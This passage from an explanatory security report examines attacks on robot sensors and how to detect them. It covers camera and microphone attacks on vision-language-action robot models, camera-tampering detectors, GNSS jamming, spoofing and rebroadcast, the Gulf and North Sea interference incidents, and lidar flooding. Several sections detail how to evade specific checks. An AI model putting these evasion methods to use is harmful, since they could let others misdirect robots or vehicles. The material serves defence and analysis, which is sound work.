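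The arm failed in ways that could hurt someone. It opened its gripper and dropped what it was holding, hit objects or its surroundings, picked up the wrong thing, or moved erratically.

In the microphone tests, losing the instruction did the most damage in simulated tasks where the scene stayed the same and only the goal changed. No model completed more than about 10% of those. In other tasks, the models could often guess what to do from the picture. Completing a task this way counts as success in the table, but a robot starting work without an instruction is also a safety problem. The added command was most effective against OpenVLA-OFT, the model designed to follow instructions most closely.

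As a defence, Lu and colleagues retrained the models on data in which 30% of the examples contained one of the six camera attacks. For medium-strength attacks on OpenVLA, average success rose from 24% to 68% with laser stripes and from almost nothing to 44% with blur. It rose only from 42% to 45% with light projection and stayed at 16% with truncation. On clean images, retraining lowered success by an average of only 1.4 percentage points across all models and task groups, although pi0 lost nearly 8 points on long tasks.

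These gains apply to simulated attacks of the same six kinds used in training. Lu and colleagues didn't report testing the retrained models on the real arm or against the microphone attacks. Retraining can't help when the lens is taped over, so the system needs a separate check that the image is usable.

### Detecting a spoiled picture

The checks that need the least computation measure sharpness and contrast. Contrast is the spread between the light and dark parts of an image. One measure of sharpness is *g*, the average difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels. A picture of a street has many edges and a high *g*, but when tape covers the lens, the picture has almost no edges and *g* is close to zero.

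Night, fog and glare also remove edges, so a fixed limit on *g* would cause false alarms in those conditions. *Comparative study and enhancement of Camera Tampering Detection algorithms* (2016) noted that fog and water droplets can put an image out of focus much as tampering does. Engineers therefore compare the current image with what the same camera normally produces.

Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, do this with a short history of clean frames. Let *g\** be the average sharpness of those frames and *μ\** their average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255. In their main test, the detector reports a covered lens if three conditions hold:

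- sharpness *g* is below 0.45 × *g\**
- brightness *μ* differs from *μ\** by more than 20 but no more than 45
- *μ* itself is between 60 and 120.

Suppose the camera normally has a sharpness of 20 and a brightness of 100. A grey cloth that reduces these to 6 and 70 meets all three conditions. Black tape that reduces the brightness to 3 fails the second and third. Ma and colleagues set these limits to exclude extreme changes in lighting, but the limits also exclude the darkest covers. A separate rule covers very large jumps in brightness, but it detected only 49% of the abrupt scene changes in their test, compared with 94% of the covers that the first rule was designed for. The detector also raised an alarm in 4% of clean sequences and 10% of sequences with a sudden change in lighting.

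The detector never adds a suspicious frame to its history. Otherwise, a cover left in place would soon count as normal and the alarm would stop. This doesn't protect against dirt that builds up over weeks, because each day's slightly worse picture passes as clean and lowers the reference for later frames. To catch gradual buildup, an operator also needs a permanent reference from the day the lens was last cleaned.

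The detector also receives a signal when the camera switches between day and night modes, and it ignores sudden scene changes at that moment. It still applies the rule for covered lenses, so an attacker can't evade that rule by covering the lens during the switch.

Comparing the current image with a stored view can catch a turned camera, which checks of sharpness and brightness usually miss. Ma and colleagues' detector raised an alarm for only 3 of 80 shifted views. Subtracting a clean reference frame from the current one, pixel by pixel, caught 77 of the 80, but also raised false alarms on 31% of clean sequences and on every sudden change in lighting. Nightfall and glare change nearly every pixel, and fog hides the landmarks that a more careful comparison would use. When Ma and colleagues matched distinctive points between images, they caught every shifted view they sampled but got false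 alarms on half of the clean clips.

A stored view is of little use on a moving robot because the surroundings keep changing. Even the sharpness reference becomes unreliable if the robot turns from a brick wall to a plain one. Parts of the robot's own body that are always in the frame make a better reference.

Engineers can train a model on images of clean and dirty lenses to mark the areas that dirt blocks. Dirt is easier to detect when the robot is moving, because it stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves past. Raindrops and glare from a low sun can look like dirt, and fog can look like a thin film over the whole lens. In the dark, the image may have too little detail to tell a dirty lens from a clean one.

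Learned detectors may also work only on the cameras they were trained on. Ma and colleagues adapted an image-recognition network to detect covered, defocused and moved cameras. On new footage from the same camera, it caught 89% of the tampered frames and raised false alarms on about 5% of normal ones. On a second camera, every setting that caught any tampering exceeded that false-alarm rate. A dirt detector faces a similar risk whenever the manufacturer changes the lens or the camera's position.

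Frozen-frame checks look for a picture that has stopped updating. Electrical noise makes a live camera's pixel values differ slightly from frame to frame, even in a still scene. If several frames are identical, the software has probably frozen or someone is resending an old image. Night, glare and dense fog can also trigger the check. Video compression may smooth away the noise in a dark scene or in fog that hides most detail, and overexposed pixels all have the same maximum value. Tape over the lens passes the check because the camera still produces fresh, noisy, dark frames. A replayed recording of a moving scene also passes.

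Most of Ma and colleagues' test attacks were computer-generated, and they say that no public dataset contains continuous video of people physically tampering with cameras. Their detector seems to perform worse outside the conditions it was designed for. On 4.5 million frames of other researchers' video, with covered, defocused and moved views, it caught only 2% to 3% of the tampered frames. Most of that tampering was of kinds it was never designed to detect, but an attacker can choose one of them. A protester's sign is also a difficult case, because its lettering has edges of its own and Ma and colleagues class objects close to the lens as ambiguous.

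### How many alarms are real

Even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose an operator has 1,000 cameras and checks each one every minute. That makes 1,000 × 1,440 = 1.44 million checks a day. At one false alarm per 100,000 checks, the operator gets 14.4 false alarms a day. If someone really covers one camera each day and the system catches 95% of these cases, there are 0.95 real alarms a day on average. The share of alarms that are real is

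0.95 / (0.95 + 14.4) ≈ 6%.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A person can look at 15 pictures in a few minutes, but sending a technician out 15 times a day to find one covered lens would be expensive. Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more attacks. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would still leave the share of alarms that are real between 6% and 7%, while cutting false alarms to one in a million checks would raise it to about 40%.

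A false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 checks is itself a demanding assumption. Ma and colleagues recorded no false alarms in 9.09 hours of normal video, equivalent to about 545 one-minute checks. With 95% confidence, that result rules out only rates above 0.33 false alarms per camera per hour. A rate just below that limit would produce nearly 8,000 false alarms a day across 1,000 cameras. To show a rate below one in 100,000 with the same confidence, an operator would need about 300,000 independent checks of normal video without a false alarm. A thousand cameras checked once a minute would complete that many in five hours, but if the weather stayed dry, the test would not show how often rain causes false alarms.

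A common remedy for false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row. This helps less when false alarms persist, and a raindrop that blurs the lens at 10:00 is probably still there at 10:01. If *q* is the chance that one false alarm is followed by another, requiring two in a row leaves 14.4 × *q* false alarms a day. If false alarms were independent, the chance of two in a row on the same camera would be 1 in 10 billion, and the operator would see this about once in 19 years.

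If *q* is 0.5, the system raises 7.2 false alarms a day, and about 12% of all alarms are real, assuming it still catches 95% of coverings. If *q* is 0.9, as it might be in steady rain, there are 13 false alarms a day and about 7% of all alarms are real. Even requiring ten detections in a row would then leave between five and six false alarms a day, and the operator would learn of a real covering at least nine minutes late.

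Comparing cameras with their neighbours is a more direct way to account for weather. If 200 cameras in one district blur within a few minutes, rain is the likely cause, but one dark camera among clear ones is worth checking. Operators still shouldn't dismiss group alarms automatically, because the thieves in Winona took every camera the city had.

Waiting is much worse for a robot. At 4 mph, a pavement robot covers about 107 metres between one-minute checks, so it has to check its camera at least every second. At the same false-alarm rate per check, each robot would raise a false alarm about once every 28 hours of operation, and a fleet of 1,000 running around the clock would raise 864 a day. A person can't review each one before the robot has to react.

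## Checking that a reported position is true

A false satellite position looks like any other pair of coordinates, whereas a covered camera usually leaves signs in its picture. To check a position, a defender has to examine the signals used to calculate it and the equipment that processed them. For the delivery robot, the main danger is a false position that puts it at the customer's door while it is still 400 metres away.

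### How a receiver computes its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts a repeating code and a message that gives its orbit and the time. The receiver works out how long the code took to arrive and multiplies that time by the speed of light to get a distance. Satellites carry atomic clocks, but the receiver has a cheap one, so its clock error adds the same amount to every distance it measures. For satellite *i*, the measured distance is

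*ρᵢ* = |*sᵢ* − *r*| + *c* × *b* + *eᵢ*

where *sᵢ* is the satellite's position, *r* the receiver's position, *c* the speed of light, *b* the receiver's clock error and *eᵢ* whatever small errors remain. The receiver has four unknowns: three coordinates and its clock error. Each satellite supplies one equation, so it needs at least four satellites.

Signals travel at the speed of light, so a delay of 100 nanoseconds adds about 30 metres to a measured distance. If all the signals are equally late, the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock and still computes the right position, but if only one is late, the computed position moves. An attacker who can delay each signal separately can therefore choose where the receiver appears to be.

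GPS signals are easy to overpower because they travel more than 20,000 km to reach the ground. Jacobs, in *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz*, compares them to the output of a 20-watt bulb spread over the whole Earth. Other things being equal, a signal sent from 100 metres away is 40 billion times stronger at the receiver than one sent from 20,000 km away.

Civil satellite navigation signals are also easy to imitate. Their codes are public because manufacturers need them to build receivers, and most of the signals carry nothing to prove who sent them. Hunt writes in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* that until recently only military signals had security features.

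### Jamming, spoofing, rebroadcast and gradual capture

An attacker can jam a target without knowing anything about it, by transmitting enough noise on the satellite frequencies to hide the codes. *GPU-accelerated Direct Geolocation of GNSS Interference* (2025) reports that US regulators fined a New Jersey man $32,000 in 2013 after his jammer accidentally disrupted Newark Airport.

A spoofer transmits imitation satellite signals with delays that fit a false position. In the simplest version, the imitations overwhelm the real signals and the receiver's position jumps. The attacker has to imitate every satellite system the receiver uses, or jam any it doesn't imitate, which is one reason Kim and colleagues' outdoor attack failed at first.

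Rebroadcasting needs no imitation at all. The attacker picks up genuine signals with one antenna and retransmits them near the target. Suppose that antenna is at position *a* and the signals take an extra time *τ* to reach the robot. Each measured distance becomes

*ρᵢ* = |*sᵢ* − *a*| + *c* × (*b* + *τ*) + *eᵢ*

This has the same form as the original equation, so the receiver computes the position of the attacker's antenna and adds the delay to its clock error. Someone with an antenna at the customer's door could make a robot 400 metres away report that it had arrived. A more capable attacker can delay each satellite's signal separately before passing it on, and so make the receiver report a chosen position where there is no antenna.

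In gradual capture, the attacker avoids the jump by starting with imitations that line up with the real signals at the robot's antenna, so the computed position doesn't change. Once the receiver is following the stronger imitations, the attacker slowly shifts them. The attacker must know where the antenna is and how it is moving, which is much harder with a robot travelling along a pavement than with one parked at a depot.

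### False positions without a radio attack

Someone who controls the equipment can change the reported position without tampering with the radio signals. The robot's receiver passes its coordinates to the main computer, where malicious software can replace them. The receiver has worked correctly, so none of its internal checks will raise an alarm.

Ships provide the best-documented examples. Large vessels broadcast their identity, position, speed and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and a crew that wants to hide its movements can broadcast a false position. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) examines the *Hyperion*, a tanker that several governments sanctioned for carrying Russian oil. Its broadcasts placed it on land near Vladivostok, while other ships on the same route at the time showed nothing unusual, so the researchers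 concluded that the tanker was probably falsifying its own position.

One estimate is that between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships broadcast false positions in just over two months, depending on how strict the definition of an anomaly is. Switching the broadcasts off would be simpler, but insurers and ports treat silence as a warning sign. A false position near a port is meant to fool regulators and analysts who follow the ship from a distance, since anyone who can see the ship knows where it is.

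Phones have the same weakness. Developers can set a false location on a phone to test their apps, and an owner can use similar tools to deceive an app. The app can look for signs of this, but it runs on a device that the owner controls. If the delivery company concludes that a customer is beside the robot because the phone and the robot report the same coordinates, it is relying on a location that the customer can fake.

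### Gulf shipping after 28 February

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Within a day, ships in the Gulf appeared to be at airports, on Iranian land and at a nuclear power plant. Windward's *Widespread GPS Jamming Hits 1,000-plus Ships in the Middle East* counted more than 1,100 affected ships in the first 24 hours, out of roughly 10,000 in the area. Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking analysis, based this count on AIS broadcasts but did not define an affected ship.

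Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf* put the first day's total at 276, about a quarter of Windward's. Both used tracking data, but Lloyd's List counted only cargo-carrying ships, while Windward included tugs and offshore vessels, which probably explains part of the gap. In The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*, a third company, Starboard Maritime Intelligence, said at least 1,000 ships had encountered problems since the strikes began.

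The two main counts still differed a week later. For 7 March, Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* gives more than 1,650 ships, while Lloyd's List's *GNSS interference incidents in the Middle East Gulf are on the rise* gives 559. Both companies report that the number had risen since the first day.

Neither set of figures is entirely consistent. Lloyd's List later restated its first-day count as 283. It also reported 2,694 affected vessels over the first eight days, but had found only 655 different ships by about 3 March. The larger total may include the same ship several times, since it averages 337 a day, which is within the range of the daily counts. Windward's *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,100 for the first two weeks of the war in one passage, but Windward had already reported that many on the first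 day.

Counts of "events" are even harder to compare. Windward recorded about 978,000 worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. The Gulf region accounted for 98% of them, or more than 10,000 a day. Lloyd's List recorded 3,719 incidents there in the first eight days of the war, or about 465 a day. The companies must be using very different definitions. Lloyd's List described incidents lasting several hours, so Windward may be splitting similar episodes into many events.

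Official advisories support the general picture but don't settle the numbers. On 10 March the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which warns merchant ships about threats, reported more than 600 disruptions in 24 hours affecting several hundred "maritime assets", based on open-source monitoring and reports from ships (JMIC, 2026). By 12 April, JMIC was describing the interference as sporadic and localised. The interference had not ended by November, when *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reported that jamming was targeting up to 1,000 ships a day and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

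The effects can extend beyond navigation because other equipment gets its position or time from the same signals. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, told Hunt that in a spoofed area, a beacon worn by a sailor who falls overboard would very probably send the wrong location. The delivery robot also depends on these signals if it uses satellite time to label its temperature readings.

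### The North Sea on 9 November

On the evening of 9 November 2026, aircraft over the North Sea and neighbouring countries lost reliable satellite navigation for about 20 minutes. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) cites a count of around 50 aircraft from the tracking site GPSwise. UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) reports that the data analyst John Wiseman first estimated about 80. Two weeks later, according to Antena 3, The Telegraph reported a figure of 140 from Hexbird, which Wiseman runs. The two higher figures are therefore not independent estimates.

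Far fewer pilots reported trouble. Seven aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport told controllers about it, and all landed safely using other navigation aids. The Belgian air navigation service received no reports that day, although Wiseman's reconstruction included aircraft over Belgium. The reconstruction and the pilot reports are compatible, because losing satellite navigation is an immediate problem for a pilot following a satellite-guided approach, but a pilot at cruising height may be able to carry on with backup systems.

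Wiseman estimated that the source was in the North Sea, 148 to 204 km north of the Dutch island of Texel, at a height that would fit a transmitter on a ship. Raymaker and colleagues give a formula that shows how a single ship could affect such a large area. Radio signals at these frequencies travel roughly in straight lines, so the Earth's curvature limits their reach to about

*d* = 4.12 × (√*hₜ* + √*hᵣ*) km,

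where *hₜ* and *hᵣ* are the heights of the transmitter and receiver in metres. For a transmitter 20 metres above the sea and an airliner at 10,000 metres, the limit is about 430 km. For a pavement robot with its antenna 1 metre above the ground, it is about 23 km. Robots in Amsterdam would have been well below the horizon even though aircraft above the city were not. A map of affected aircraft is therefore a poor guide to the risk at street level.

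### What tracking data can show about the cause

Aircraft broadcast a rating of how reliable their reported position is, and analysts look for interference where several aircraft's ratings drop together. *Wide-Area GNSS Interference Monitoring with CYGNSS GNSS-R Delay-Doppler Noise Floor Observations* (2026) used this method near a US missile range. It treated interference as present only if the military had announced a test and at least four aircraft simultaneously reported a rating of 6 or lower. A different cutoff or number of aircraft would give a different count from the same broadcasts.

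Ship counts can change even more depending on the rule used. Raymaker and colleagues looked for ships that appeared to be on land, moved faster than 60 knots, or were more than 5 km from where their earlier course should have taken them. Their strict rule counted a ship only if at least 70% of its positions over 30 minutes were impossible, while their loose rule required only one impossible position. At its monthly peak, a suspicious area near the Canary Islands contained 7 ships under the strict rule and 403 under the loose one.

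Tracking data can often separate jamming from spoofing. Jammed ships tend to stop reporting positions, while spoofed ships report false ones that form circles, straight lines or a cluster at an airport. Windward's "jamming" counts include both, so they don't show how many ships lost their position and how many received a false one. Comparing a track with other data can reveal that it is false. In March, many ships seemed to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the tracking company MarineTraffic recognised the tracks as false because they didn't match the ships' reported headings.

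A strange track from a single ship is weak evidence of an attack. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (Park, Cho and Son, 2026) examined about 966 million messages from Korean waters and found that most apparent anomalies had other causes, such as two ships using the same identity number or equipment resending old data. One ship's reported position strayed on all 47 days it operated while nearby ships' positions stayed normal, which suggests a faulty sensor.

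Park and colleagues therefore looked for several ships with the same problem at the same time and place. They found 48 events that looked like spoofing and 98 that looked like jamming. In one apparent jamming event, five ships southwest of Jeju Island stopped reporting together for 977 seconds while 356 others nearby continued. The researchers had no confirmed cases to test their method against, so its error rate is unknown. The method is also unsuited to detecting an attack on one target, because it discards anomalies that affect only one ship. Raymaker and colleagues' 5 km threshold would also miss the robot's 400-metre error, because the error is too small.

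Repeated patterns in false positions can link incidents. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after its reported position jumped onto a false straight track. Raymaker and colleagues found other ships on the same false line five months earlier, at a latitude that matched to the fifth decimal place, or about a metre. The match is good evidence of a common source but doesn't show who operated that source. They also found persistent spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the war, so the war did not start all of the interference counted in 2026.

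Identifying who is causing the interference takes other evidence. Faragher told Lloyd's List that neighbouring countries defending themselves against Iranian drones were the most likely source of new interference near the United Arab Emirates and Oman, though he also thought Iran was trying to prevent use of the strait. Jacobs reports that nobody had acknowledged responsibility.

In the North Sea, a Russian navy corvette was escorting three sanctioned cargo ships near the estimated source. A former naval intelligence officer said the warship was "almost certainly" the source. Hexbird said its analysis neither identified the convoy as the source nor ruled it out, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Time This Far West* (2026). The convoy's location makes it a plausible source, but six Russian-flagged ships were in the wider area, and the Dutch authorities were still investigating in mid-November.

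Recordings of the interference itself are more useful. Jacobs describes how researchers located jammers in Ukraine by attaching phones to drones and mapping satellite signal strength. *Chasing Lightning* (2026) traced powerful bursts of interference to a satellite outside the navigation systems, using data that included second-by-second readings from ground stations. An operator who wants to know why a robot's position was wrong should therefore save the receiver's signal measurements as well as its coordinates.

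### Checks inside the receiver

The table shows which attacks each receiver check can reveal. "One source" means that all the false signals come from a single transmitter.

| Check | Jamming | Abrupt spoofing | Gradual capture | Rebroadcast | Altered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal power | Usually | Often | Sometimes | Often | No |
| Clock | No | Often | Rarely | Often | No |
| Direction of arrival | Often | If one source | If one source | If one source | No |
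| Consistency among satellites | No | If the false set is incomplete | Sometimes, during the takeover | Rarely | No |
| Signed messages | No | If the attacker forges messages | If the attacker forges messages | No | No |

**Signal power.** Real satellite signals are weaker than the receiver's own background noise, so the total power at the antenna barely changes as satellites rise and set. Receivers automatically adjust their amplification to the incoming power, and a sudden adjustment suggests that someone nearby is transmitting. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) cites a 2003 paper on this check, which is cheap because many receivers already report the necessary figures.

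Power checks work well against jammers and crude spoofers. An attacker can defeat them by keeping the fake signals only slightly stronger than the real ones, as in gradual capture. The checks also produce false alarms when the robot passes faulty electronics or a van whose driver is jamming a tracker.

A receiver can detect some false signals by monitoring its clock error, which normally changes smoothly. If an attacker rebroadcasts signals from an antenna 400 metres away, the signals arrive at least 1.3 microseconds late, and the clock error jumps by that amount. If the uncertainty in the receiver's clock prediction grows by 10 nanoseconds each second, the jump is obvious from one second to the next. But if the attacker first jams the receiver for a little over two minutes, the uncertainty grows to 1.3 microseconds and can hide the jump.

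Gradual capture also defeats the clock check, because the attacker can keep the apparent clock error steady while changing the reported position. Comparing satellite time with mobile network time is too coarse to catch small delays, since an error of 1 millisecond in network time corresponds to 300 km of distance. The comparison will still catch someone replaying a recording from ten minutes ago.

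**Direction of arrival.** Real signals come from satellites spread across the sky, but a spoofer usually sends all its imitations from one place. A receiver with two antennas can detect this because each signal reaches one slightly before the other. For antennas a distance *D* apart, the difference in phase, meaning the position within the radio wave's cycle, is

360° × *D* × cos *θ* / *λ*,

where *θ* is the angle between the signal's direction and the line joining the antennas, and *λ* is the wavelength, about 19 cm for the main civil signals. With antennas 9.5 cm apart, a satellite directly overhead gives a difference of 0°. One that is 30° above the horizon, in line with the antennas, gives about 156°. If eight supposed satellites all give the same difference, they are almost certainly one transmitter.

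Checking the direction of incoming signals is the strongest receiver check against both gradual capture and rebroadcasting, because perfect timing doesn't hide where a false signal comes from. With enough antennas, the receiver can also reduce its sensitivity towards a jammer and keep using the satellites. An attacker needs several synchronised transmitters around the target to defeat the direction check, which is difficult while the target is moving. Buildings also complicate the check because reflected signals arrive from the wrong direction even without an attack. Faragher told Hunt that protective antennas already exist but that replacing equipment takes time and money.

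**Consistency among satellites.** Four satellites are enough to compute a position, so any others provide a check. With eight satellites from one system, a receiver has four extra measurements. It finds the position that best fits all eight and calculates a residual for each satellite, which is the difference between that satellite's measurement and the fit.

Suppose ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 5 metres. The sum of the eight squared residuals should then average about 100 square metres, and an alarm limit of 462 square metres would produce one false alarm in 1,000 checks. An attacker who changes one distance by 400 metres will normally push the sum far above this limit, but if the attacker changes all eight distances to match a position at the customer's door, the sum stays around 100 square metres and the receiver accepts the position.

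A consistency check catches attacks that fake only some of the signals a receiver uses. For example, a receiver that uses both GPS and Galileo can detect that one system places the robot at the door while the other places it 400 metres away. An attacker can defeat the check by faking both systems consistently, or by jamming one and faking the other. Simply rebroadcasting real signals also passes the check because it preserves the relationships among them.

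Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication, which lets receivers check that navigation messages are genuine, became available for operational use in 2025. Each satellite adds short authentication tags to its messages and reveals the key needed to check them about 30 seconds later. The receiver can confirm that the new key belongs to a chain whose starting key Galileo has digitally signed. A forger can't produce valid tags until the key is public. Tags forged after that arrive too late, and the receiver can reject them if it has an independent clock accurate enough to detect the delay.

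The robot needs a receiver that supports the service and a view of enough Galileo satellites, though tall buildings may block that view. Ordinary GPS signals have no such tags, so a receiver that combines GPS and Galileo can still use unauthenticated data to calculate its position. At 4 mph, the robot travels about 54 metres during the 30-second delay, so it may have to wait at the door for confirmation.

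The signature authenticates the message from which the receiver calculates the satellite's position, *sᵢ*, but not the signal's arrival time, from which the receiver measures the distance, *ρᵢ*. Someone who relays genuine messages with altered delays can therefore create a false position without breaking any cryptography. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) cites 2023 research on relay attacks that bypass message authentication and on replay attacks against Galileo's service. Signatures also can't stop a jammer from blocking the message.

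*GalSAS-SDR-SIM* is a simulator for another Galileo service, the Signal Authentication Service, which is intended to authenticate both the signal used for measuring distance and the message it carries. Authenticating both makes the signal much harder to imitate. A fast enough rebroadcast can still deceive the receiver because it delivers the genuine signal, so the receiver also needs to check its clock or the direction the signal comes from.

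### Choices for the delivery robot

The cheapest useful change is to require more than a satellite position before unlocking a delivery robot's lid. Even when nobody has falsified the position, it is weak evidence in a city, where signals reflecting off buildings can shift it by more than the distance between two front doors. It also doesn't show who is standing there.

The robot could display a new four-digit code at each stop and ask the customer to enter it in the app. The server would unlock the lid only if that code came from the customer's account. A thief who spoofed the robot's position would still need access to the account, and stealing the account alone wouldn't reveal the code. An accomplice beside the robot could still read the code out to whoever controls the account, so the company also has to protect customers' logins. This check requires a small screen on the robot and a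 working phone for the customer, and it adds a few seconds to each delivery.

Short-range radio contact between the phone and the robot would be more convenient because the customer wouldn't have to type anything. But two accomplices, one near the customer and the other near the robot, can relay the signal, and ordinary Bluetooth doesn't reliably rule this out. Systems that measure the signal's travel time are harder to fool, but both devices need suitable hardware.

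The company should also choose a receiver that uses several satellite systems and reports its power, clock and consistency checks. This adds little to the cost of the robot, but someone has to decide what happens after an alarm. Suppose 1,000 robots each make 20 deliveries a day, and reflections or stray interference trigger alarms on 0.5% of them, or 100 a day. If an employee paid $30 an hour spends three minutes on each alarm, the reviews cost $150 a day. With $50 of groceries in each robot, they would have to prevent three thefts a day to cover that cost.

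If the robot already requires a code, most of those reviews are unnecessary. The receiver's alarms are still useful for navigation. The robot can also check its satellite position against its wheel and motion sensor readings, although a slow drift may go undetected there too. Galileo authentication is worth enabling if the receiver supports it. A second antenna is harder to justify for a robot that delivers groceries, but could make sense for one that carries medicines or crosses busy roads.

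If the robot's lid opens only with both a valid position and a code, anyone with a jammer can stop customers from collecting their orders. The company could instead accept the code alone when the position is missing, and ask an employee to look through the robot's camera when a reported position fails a check. An attacker could then use a jammer to avoid the position check, but would still need the code and the customer's account.

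## Detecting false signals at other sensors

A GNSS spoofer sends a receiver the kind of signal it is designed to accept. Signal injection can also exploit a sensor's response to things it was not designed to measure. The delivery robot's motion sensor and temperature probe are both vulnerable to this, and the lidar, radar, microphones and airspeed sensors on many cars, drones and larger robots have similar weaknesses.

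### How a disturbance becomes a reading

A sensor turns a physical quantity into a voltage, and the electronics behind it receive only that voltage. *Siren Song* (2025), which studies sound attacks on the motion sensors in virtual-reality headsets, models the result as a sum:

*ŝ(t)* = *s(t)* + *A₀* × *sₐ(t)*

Here *s(t)* is the signal from real movement, *sₐ(t)* is the signal from the sound, and *A₀* is the share of the sound that reaches the sensor. The total, *ŝ(t)*, is not enough to work out how much came from each part.

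Software can often discard a disturbance that keeps its original form, because it oscillates much faster than a robot can move or food can warm up. But resonance, rectification and slow sampling can make the disturbance stronger or slower, so that it looks more like a real measurement.

A motion sensor contains a tiny mass on springs. Sound at the mass's natural frequency makes it vibrate strongly, just as small, well-timed pushes make a swing go higher. This effect is called resonance. *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, an early study from 2015, notes that manufacturers often keep the resonant frequency secret or place it just above human hearing. A frequency that high protects the sensor from most everyday noise but not from ultrasound.

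**Rectification.** Real amplifiers slightly distort their input. For an input *x*, the output is roughly *a* × *x* + *b* × *x*². If a disturbance swings evenly between +*A* and −*A*, the first term averages to zero, but the second leaves a steady offset of *b* × *A*²/2 because squares are never negative. An attacker who slowly varies the strength of the disturbance also varies the offset, which can imitate a changing temperature or a voice.

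Slow sampling can produce a steady offset without any distortion. In photographs of a clock taken every 61 minutes, the minute hand seems to advance one minute each time, although it has also made a full turn. In photographs taken every 60 minutes, it seems to have stopped. Similarly, a converter that takes *fₛ* samples a second records a vibration of frequency *f* as one of frequency |*f* − *n* × *fₛ*|, where *n* is the whole number that makes the result smallest. When the recorded frequency is close to zero, a fast vibration looks like a constant tilt or turn.

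Giechaskiel and Rasmussen point out that a system's vulnerability depends on how it picks up the false signal and how it digitises that signal. A defender can therefore work on either step.

### Lidar

A lidar fires laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance to an object is *d* = *c* × *t*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between the pulse and its echo. Early attackers captured the lidar's pulses and sent them back. A pulse has to reach the attacker before it can be sent back, so this method can't make a false object appear closer than the attacker. Later researchers synchronised their own pulses with the lidar's scan, which let them place false objects closer.

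Randomised timing defeats these attacks, though manufacturers added it mainly to stop lidars from interfering with each other. Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that their attack on lidar-based positioning also depends on a known scan pattern. An earlier attack of this type, *SLAMSpoof* (2025), assumes that the robot follows a fixed route and finds its position by lidar alone.

Sato and colleagues flooded the lidar's receiver with pulses until false echoes replaced the real ones, hiding objects despite the lidar's randomised timing. Some manufacturers make flooding harder with pulse fingerprinting, in which the lidar sends pairs of pulses with a varying gap and rejects echoes with the wrong gap. On two Hesai lidars, an ordinary flood removed only about 20% of the points because of fingerprinting. A Livox lidar's fingerprint was too simple to stop the flood.

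A denser flood is more likely to contain two pulses with the right gap, but it overheats the attacker's laser. Sato and colleagues prevented overheating by resting the laser while the lidar scanned in other directions. Indoors, with the laser 2 metres away, their adaptive attack removed 96% of the points from one Hesai lidar and all of them from the other. Outdoors, it hid a car 12 metres away 98% of the time over 15 seconds. Hiding a wider area leaves the laser less time to cool, and on one lidar the removal rate fell from 96% across 20 degrees to 38% across 60.

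When the car carrying the lidar drove at 60 km/h, the adaptive attack hid a pedestrian every time at distances above 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres it succeeded 50% of the time, but this result is hard to interpret because the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that distance without an attack. The crash into a mock car, mentioned earlier, involved an older lidar with a predictable scan and a vehicle travelling at no more than 5 km/h.

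Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, responded by randomising the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the gap. The lidar accepts a pair of echoes only if

|*Δt̂* − *Δt*| ≤ *τ* and |*r̂* − *r*| ≤ *ε*,

where *Δt* and *r* are the gap and strength ratio it sent, *Δt̂* and *r̂* are the ones it received, and *τ* and *ε* are the permitted errors. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses by the same proportion, so the ratio survives the trip.

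With a pedestrian 40 metres away, the strength check protected 73% of the points during a flood, whereas none were protected without it. Nonaka and colleagues applied the check to recordings from two separate scans, so they have not yet shown it working live. They also tested it only against the original flood. An attacker who also varied the strength of the false pulses might match the expected ratio more often, and one who relayed the lidar's own pulses would reproduce that ratio.

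Sato and colleagues expect software to recognise a flood of false lidar points easily by its scattered pattern, even though each point looks genuine by itself. Recovering the hidden pedestrian is much harder because the real echoes are missing. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes an attempt to recover the scene from the receiver's full record of light instead of the distances the lidar computed from it.

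Laser spoofing requires precise aim throughout the attack, according to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), but radio interference requires less. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used radio interference to disturb five commercial lidars and hid an object from 5 metres away. They also added more than 16,000 false points to one older lidar's view, while earlier laser attacks had added fewer than 3,000.

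*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that flat mirrors, without any electronics, can redirect a lidar's laser beams so that it detects objects that aren't there or misses real ones. The paper uses a driving simulator to show how this can cause hazardous driving. Fingerprinting would not flag the reflected pulses because they are the lidar's own.

### Radar

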